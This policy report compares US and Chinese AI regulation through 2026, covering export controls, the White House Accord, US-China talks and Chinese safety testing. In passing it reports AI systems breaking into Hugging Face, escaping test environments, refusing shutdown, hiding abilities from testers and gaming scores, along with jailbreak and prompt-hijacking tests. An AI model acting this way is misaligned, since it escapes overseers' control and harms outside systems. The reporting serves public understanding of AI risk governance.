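### Biden's order and the AI Action Plan

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of very large models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later issued a new one aimed at "global AI dominance". According to Abiri, Trump treated AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership.

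DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the repeal of Biden's order, so R1 can't have caused the repeal, although David Sacks soon cited the model as vindication. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in July 2024. The party complained that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and the second complaint has nothing to do with China.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, discourages state regulation but also supports some safety work. In it, the White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when handing out some federal money, which put pressure on states to regulate less. The White House also asked CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, called for DNA suppliers to screen their customers, and recommended more research into how AI models work inside. Officials who want to beat China have their own reason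 to support testing frontier models, since they need to know what an enemy could do with American ones.

### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. According to Abiri, supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. Companies also had a commercial reason to want the ban, because one national rule, or none, would cost them less than 50 different state rules.

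The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws. Many Republicans had turned against it, including governors who wanted to keep their powers and senators who wanted to protect children or musicians from AI companies. In December 2025 Trump instead told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so that plan depends on the courts.

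Newsom signed a frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after his veto. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, which requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has passed a frontier law too.

These laws survived partly because they require less. Under SB 1047, a company that had spent $100 million on computing for a model could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation that caused serious harm. SB 53 limits the fine to $1 million per violation and doesn't require an outside audit. Publishing a plan also takes very little time, so it is hard to argue that requiring one would let China catch up. The race argument may therefore have influenced what the states required more than whether they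 passed a law.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards against hacking. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company in a letter that it would need a licence to give either model to anyone abroad, or to any foreign national inside the United States, including its own employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers.

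Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter. The act lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Lutnick also cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which draws on Bloomberg's copy of the letter.

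It isn't clear that the act covers foreign customers' use of Fable 5, because the weights stay in the United States and the customers use the model over the internet. Export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not control this kind of remote access. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) calls the Commerce Department's authority unsettled for the same reason. The department itself had advised that remote use of rented chips was not an export. No court ruled on the Fable order, because Lutnick withdrew it within three weeks.

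Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. Bloomberg reported that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The immediate trigger was Amazon's report that someone could get around Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same.

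Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Just Security wrote that nobody had explained why the department singled out Anthropic, and that this had led some to suspect a vendetta. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

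On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman did not object to extensive safety tests, but said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

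In this case, fear of China supported a restriction harsher than anything in SB 53. It took two of the strongest American models off the market for over two weeks, though Anthropic could presumably keep developing their successors. When Lutnick approved Fable again, he said the work had strengthened "America's leadership in AI" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The administration considered ordinary safety rules a handicap in the race, but it had made up its own rule in a private letter, with no published standard that a company could have met in advance. Anthropic said it supported a legal power to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts.

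### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. Each company promised four kinds of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work
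3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. A committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

Nobody can enforce these promises in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so each can choose its own. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

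Trump cited competition with China as his reason for going no further. He insisted that the United States could not let fear of the risks slow it down, according to CNN coverage cited in caleaeuropeana.ro's *Marile companii americane din domeniul AI au semnat la Casa Albă* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

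Accidents and public opinion created the pressure to sign an accord, while the race argument seems to have kept it voluntary. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the company had just cancelled the release of a model that failed its safety tests. Voters were pressing members of Congress to slow AI down, partly over jobs, and data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026).

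### Proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models

Some politicians want to keep Chinese models out of the United States altogether. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing Chinese AI technology, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. The ban could have made it a crime to download DeepSeek's weights. A narrower bill from June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, would bar federal agencies from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with some exceptions. Several states have banned DeepSeek's app from government devices.

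The app and the weights carry different risks. DeepSeek's app sends a user's questions to the company's servers, where the Chinese government might obtain them. A business that runs the weights on its own computers sends no data to DeepSeek, though the model might still repeat Chinese censorship or write insecure code. A ban on the app therefore protects users' data, while a ban on the weights mainly protects people from the model's output and American developers from a cheap competitor.

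A ban on importing weights would also do little to prevent misuse, since it wouldn't deter a criminal planning a cyberattack. Law-abiding users such as Airbnb would have to switch to more expensive alternatives, and CAISI would need an exception to keep testing Chinese models. In the AI Action Plan, the White House chose instead to compete by encouraging American companies to release their own open-weight models.

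### "Mutually assured deregulation"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University who is also affiliated with Yale, argues that countries weaken their own security when they drop safety rules to win the race. In "Mutually Assured Deregulation" he calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that every extra month of speed does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk. Abiri doesn't dispute that AI matters to national security, but he says deregulation could deliver the security its supporters expect only if three assumptions were true.

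The first is that speed brings a durable lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. Percentages are a poor measure of a lead, as the 3 percent gap on LiveBench showed. Measurements in months support him better. But a lead can last even if China catches up with each American model. If the United States is always six months ahead, it will have a newer model by the time China matches the previous one. The value of that lead depends on what a country can do with six months.

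The second assumption is that rules slow companies down a lot. Abiri says that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that companies report faster development when they have good internal procedures. He also credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. This is his weakest evidence, and he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. But a car maker has years to design for a new emissions limit, while an AI developer's lead may last only months, so Abiri's evidence applies better to rules about reporting and liability than to long tests or halts.

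The third assumption is that a country with fewer rules ends up safer overall. Abiri disputes this over three periods, which he takes from Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. In the near term, deregulation leaves people exposed to cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. In the medium term, AI could guide small groups through making a biological weapon, unless someone tests the models and screens DNA orders. In the long term, competing states could deploy AGI that they cannot control. American rules would reduce each of these dangers from American models, whatever China does.

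### The cost of restraint with a real rival

Abiri concludes that "the only way to win this game is not to play." The best objection is that one country can't end the race by dropping out. If the United States accepts strict limits and China doesn't, Americans lose some of their lead and some influence over how the technology develops, and they still face the dangers of Chinese AI.

Abiri's own evidence strengthens the objection. He argues that AI capabilities spread within months, which makes any lead less valuable but also weakens purely national safeguards. American safeguards against biological weapons would keep dangerous help from the public only until someone else released an equally capable model without them.

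The force of the objection varies with the rule:

| American rule | Delay for developers | What it achieves if China does nothing similar |
|---|---|---|
| Report accidents to the government | Almost none | Nearly everything it was meant to achieve |
| Protect model weights against theft | Some | Nearly everything, and it helps to keep the lead |
| Block help with weapons | Little | A few months in which to prepare, until a comparable open-weight model appears |
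| Halt training for a year | A year | Fewer accidents at American companies, and probably the loss of a six-month lead |

The race argument is a strong objection to a long halt, but a weak one to most of what American legislators have proposed. Even SB 1047 mainly required plans, audits and a way to switch a model off. Someone who believes China is a serious rival can consistently support the first three rules in the table. The argument does the most damage when people use it against all four rules as though they were equally burdensome.

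### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, helped lead the American side. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement. In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was sensible and easy to make, since neither government is known to have wanted anything else. They did not agree on a way to verify it.

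Trump and Xi went slightly further in September 2026, when they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a text from each government. The commitments are almost identical, though the White House calls the dialogue "Super Intelligence" and China's State Council calls it "AI".

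The channel can work only if companies report accidents to their own governments. Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would need to require large developers to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. An AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country would be an obvious case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. State laws like SB 53 already require some of this reporting, so the US could build on rules that the race argument nearly prevented.

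In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that work on the dialogue had begun. He also expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its new limits on rented chips. They promised more cooperation on AI and a plan for a stable relationship but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which relied on the Chinese account of the meeting. Neither promise commits developers in either country to do anything. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling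 for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

The two leaders also met Vladimir Putin. The three declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised to discuss how to reduce nuclear risks. Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) reports no promise about AI in that declaration, although joining the Lima statement would have been an obvious step for Russia.

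Trump may find it harder to deliver a larger agreement now that Democrats have won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump had less room to keep any promises he had made (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Beijing has also threatened to retaliate against the chip rule. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

### What a slowdown agreement would have to verify

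A channel for reporting AI incidents needs little verification, because each side reports its own accidents. An agreement to slow AI development would need much more, since a country that secretly broke it could gain a lead.

The two governments would first have to agree on what to limit. The size of a training run is the easiest thing to measure, because large runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. But developers keep learning to do more with less compute, so a limit that works one year may be too loose the next. They can also improve a finished model through further training, as Z.ai says it did with GLM-5.3, or distil a stronger one. An agreement that covered only the first stage of training would miss both methods.

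Inspectors would then have to find the chips and learn what they are being used for. Satellite images can show a large data centre and sometimes the heat it gives off, but not whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips could occasionally record the state of the model they are working on. A developer would declare how it had trained its model, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to check that the results matched the records.

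Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. Suppose China declared 5 million chips and secretly used 50,000 of them, or 1 percent, for a forbidden run. Inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would find at least one of the 50,000 with probability

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Undeclared chips are a much harder problem. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China is enough to build 26 clusters of 50,000 H100s each. Smuggling and secret rentals make an agreement harder to verify, and chip controls probably encourage both. The United States would also have to prove its own compliance. Its companies own far more chips and guard their methods closely, so inspections would have to satisfy China without revealing those methods.

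### How the gap affects willingness to sign

After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress. He put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and said that a leader shouldn't open up its technology to a rival. Most independent measurements of the lead are well below a year. Trump used a long lead as a reason not to cooperate, though it would also make slowing down safer.

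Suppose both countries agree to stop, but China secretly continues at America's previous pace and inspectors take three months to notice. If the United States was six months ahead, it would still have a three-month lead. If it was only two months ahead, China would now lead by a month. A large lead protects a country from cheating for a while, but the country may then see no need for an agreement. As its lead shrinks, it has more reason to want the race to end but also more to fear from cheating. Faster inspections help a country with a small lead because they reduce the lead it needs to sign safely.

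A freeze would leave China in second place. Its leaders would lose little by stopping if they believe they are almost level with the United States, but if they think they are a year behind, they would probably want something in return, such as access to chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the present gap is awkward for diplomacy, because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In his view, the modest results of September may be near the limit of what the two governments can agree on for now.

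Each government also has a reason to misstate the gap while it bargains. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could help if it led both sides to run the same tests on the same models and reach a common estimate. But neither would want to hand over its best unreleased model, which is the one the other side would most want to measure.

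## How do Chinese developers and regulators handle safety?

The race narrative assumes that China wouldn't slow down if the United States did. China already restrains its AI companies, in some respects more than the US government does, but its binding rules mostly control what AI services show to the public. They barely address weapons or loss of control over AI, and they don't limit how fast a company may train a stronger model.

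### What the law requires

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow interim measures from China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and six other agencies. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must assess its safety and register it. Baidu, a leading developer, unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could open it to everyone only at the end of August, after regulators approved it. ChatGPT gained users abroad in the meantime.

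The required tests are mostly about content. Technical requirements from 2024 list 31 risks in five groups. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. No group is dedicated to weapons or loss of control. A developer has to collect at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of them. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of a second set of questions that it should answer, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

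The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a developer could train a much stronger model and use it for its own research without registering it.

Newer rules protect consumers. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that regulators have penalized apps under this rule, including Jianying and Jimeng AI, both owned by ByteDance. Rules on services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. In its draft of these rules, the CAC proposed that companies remind users to take a break after two hours and have a human take over when a user talked of suicide.

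### Guidance on severe risks

Chinese officials write about catastrophic AI risks, but mainly in non-binding documents. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee, TC260, publishes under the CAC's guidance. In the first version, from September 2024, the committee said it could not rule out that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, a year later, it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An expert commentary on the CAC's website described the principle as a safeguard against threats to human survival.

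TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that have already refused to shut down, hidden their abilities from testers, or broken out of a test and into real systems to improve their scores. The committee also worries that AI has begun to speed up its own development. But the framework calls innovation the "first priority", and its list of safety risks includes foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. A Chinese official could therefore cite the framework to argue for more caution or for more domestic chips.

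Mills calls the controls in version 3.0 mandatory, but ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026) describes them as recommendations, which fits the committee's role.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published a more precise framework in July 2025. It covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, mass persuasion, self-replication and deception. For each danger, developers are supposed to set a "yellow line" that gives early warning and a "red line" that a model must not cross, but no law requires a company to use the framework. When the laboratory tested leading models that year, none crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. Those models are now well out of date.

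In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed commitments to test their models for dangers, set up safety teams and be more open about risks. Z.ai had gone further that May at an international summit in Seoul, where it promised to publish its own framework for handling severe risks by February 2025. The promise was not enforceable, and Z.ai missed the deadline.

Hu Naying, who works on AI safety at a Chinese government research academy, has acknowledged the weakness of such promises. She wrote in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that companies should carry out their commitments so that safety requirements don't "stay on paper". Her academy had found that some frontier models, under certain test conditions, exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. She said that China still needed better ways to test for dangerous autonomous abilities and to monitor models after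 release.

### Chen Yixin's warning

State security minister Chen Yixin's 13 September 2026 article in a CAC magazine is one of the most detailed official accounts of how Beijing sees AI risk. Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* lists his six concerns: political stability, cyberattacks, leaked secrets, foreign monopolies on technology, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare. Loss of control is not among them. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that Chen sees the risks mainly in terms of political control and foreign threats, and doesn't mention American AI executives' calls that week to slow down.

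Chen wants a national platform to monitor AI risks, stronger security reviews and faster work on specific AI laws, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also wants more research on chips and software. His article creates no legal duties, but it shows that the head of a powerful ministry thinks AI needs more control for reasons unrelated to American pressure.

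Other officials have spoken more directly about loss of control. Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". In September Wang Lihong of the CAC warned about frontier models that bypass test environments and attack outside systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In guidelines issued in May, regulators asked developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. They are now drafting a mandatory national standard for agents, which Concordia's Brian Tse says would be the first in the world.

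These officials haven't endorsed a slowdown. When American executives called for one, China Daily described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. But Dario Amodei's proposal for coordination among companies, the United States and other democracies had left China out, and China Daily objected to that exclusion in particular. Its editorial is good evidence that Beijing would reject rules written without Beijing's involvement, but weaker evidence that it would reject rules it had helped to write.

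### The proposed export ban

The proposal that deals most directly with dangerous abilities came from the ministries of commerce and science on 16 October 2026. They want to ban the export of AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping test environments or copying itself, according to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Companies would also need a licence to export a frontier model if it met any one of three conditions:

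- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its training took at least 10^26 calculations.
- It ranks in the top ten on a Chinese or international leaderboard.

A developer with 50,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, would reach the second threshold in about two months:

10^26 / (50,000 × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 5.1 million seconds ≈ 59 days

Most of this is still a draft, but companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains. The final rules may do little to restrain open-weight models. They would exempt technology already in the public domain and could give exporters of open-source AI automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

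The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. An export ban can prevent misuse, but it does much less to keep AI under human control, because a Chinese company could still build a model that escapes its tests and run it in China. One analyst quoted in Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* thinks Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset. If so, the ban would keep that ability for China's own use.

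| Measure | Does it address severe risks? | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Barely | Yes, companies serving the Chinese public |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | No | Yes |
| Rules on human-like services, July 2026 | No | Yes |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Yes | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia framework, 2025 | Yes | No |
| Industry commitments, 2024 | Partly | Only as a promise |
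| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Partly | They set expectations; a mandatory standard is in preparation |
| Export controls, October 2026 | Yes | Registration is compulsory; the rest is a draft |

### What developers publish

Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and nine had results by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

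The companies may have tested many more models privately, and Chinese law requires some tests whose results go to regulators instead of the public. The count also gives minor models the same weight as flagships, but even some flagships are released without safety results. CAISI noted that Z.ai published coding scores when it released GLM-5.2, but none for safeguards, hacking or resistance to hijacking.

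The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, grades companies' safety practices. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI a D, and Alibaba a D−. By this measure, three American companies were well ahead, and the other two, Meta and xAI, were about as careful as the Chinese companies. The grades rely heavily on what companies disclose, so they may underrate a company that does careful work in private. They also predate the Chinese models released in 2026.

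### What outside testers found

CAISI sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. CAISI then gave it ten tasks in which it had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, without saying that the purpose was malicious. GLM-5.2 never refused, although each task could run to 300 steps. Z.ai apparently trained the model to recognise openly malicious wording more than dangerous tasks.

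The second kind of request is hard to judge because defenders also write attacks to test their own systems. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because more restricted American models were less useful. A safeguard that blocked every such task would have hampered the investigation.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so these results measure how readily the models answer, not how useful the answers would be to someone planning an attack.

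CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers face, but it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without any filters that Z.ai might use on its own service. That is a fair test of what a criminal could download, though it may understate how well Z.ai protects its service.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. None of 31 public attack methods worked on it. Against new attacks that CAISI developed automatically, it held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

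Moonshot's safeguards did worse. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting to write attacks or break into a simulated network. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the institutes published this on 23 July and that Moonshot then released the model's weights. In August, K3 got out of one of UK AISI's test environments but, unlike some American models that summer, did not try to break into other companies' websites. American developers publish more about safety, but they also had the worst known accidents of 2026, perhaps partly because their models are better at hacking.

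### Why safeguards on open weights don't last

The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests and also runs filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the refusal training but not the filters, because those run on the developer's servers. They can also change the parameters that make the model refuse. The developer can't see this happen, close the user's account or recall the copies.

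In its latest framework, the TC260 committee warns that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because their safeguards are hard for outsiders to check.

CAISI's results therefore show only how easily someone can misuse GLM-5.2 by typing requests, and a determined attacker could do more. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had already used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

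A developer can get more lasting protection by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, since a user can't unlock knowledge the model never learned. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They cite no outside test of how well this worked. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them the method was a good compromise but could not remove all the risk. Ordinary programming material also contains much of what a hacker needs to know, so a developer that removed everything useful to attackers would probably have a worse coding model.

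### Competition and scarce chips

No leading Chinese developer is known to have weakened a published safety commitment and blamed competitors, as Anthropic did, but few have made commitments specific enough to need weakening. They may still be rushing. If Nathan Lambert is right that Z.ai releases models within days of finishing them, the company has little time for safety tests between training and launch. A price war in China gives companies there a reason to hurry even if they aren't trying to beat the United States.

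Chen calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition, so Chinese officials also make a race argument. They tend to use it to support self-reliance and faster development, and haven't used it to oppose safety rules as openly as some American politicians have.

A shortage of chips probably affects some kinds of safety work much more than others. Testing is cheap. At the $1.19 that UK AISI paid for one DeepSeek attempt at its simulated network, 10,000 attempts would cost about $12,000. Constant monitoring takes more computing power. If it increased a company's computing needs by 20 percent, as OpenAI's reportedly does, a company whose chips were already fully occupied could serve about a sixth fewer requests. That would affect Moonshot, which had to turn away subscribers after launching K3, much more than a company with spare chips. Safety research also competes with other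 experiments for the same chips. Chinese developers don't disclose how they divide their computing power, so outsiders can't tell how much safety work they have given up.

A chip shortage is therefore a poor excuse for failing to publish basic test results. It is a better explanation for weak monitoring.

### Would China match American restraint?

Anthropic restricted access to its best hacking model in the spring of 2026, and by November Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were limiting what outsiders could do with theirs. The Chinese companies were probably responding more to the proposed export ban than to Anthropic's example. The Chinese government would have reasons to keep such tools from criminals and foreign governments whatever the United States did.

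Testing models for severe risks before release also seems achievable. Regulators already make companies test and register public chatbots, and they could add questions about weapons, or tasks that check whether a model stays within its instructions. In early November, China's main economic planning agency promised new safety standards that would apply during development. If regulators made such tests compulsory, dozens of competing firms would have to run them, so no company would fall behind its domestic rivals by being careful.

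There is much less evidence that China would match a long halt in training. No Chinese developer is known to have stopped a training run for safety reasons, and no binding rule would force one to. Officials treat AI as a technology they can develop quickly and still control. Political control could even make AI less safe if Beijing let a trusted company or the army keep a dangerous model that it would never let the public use.
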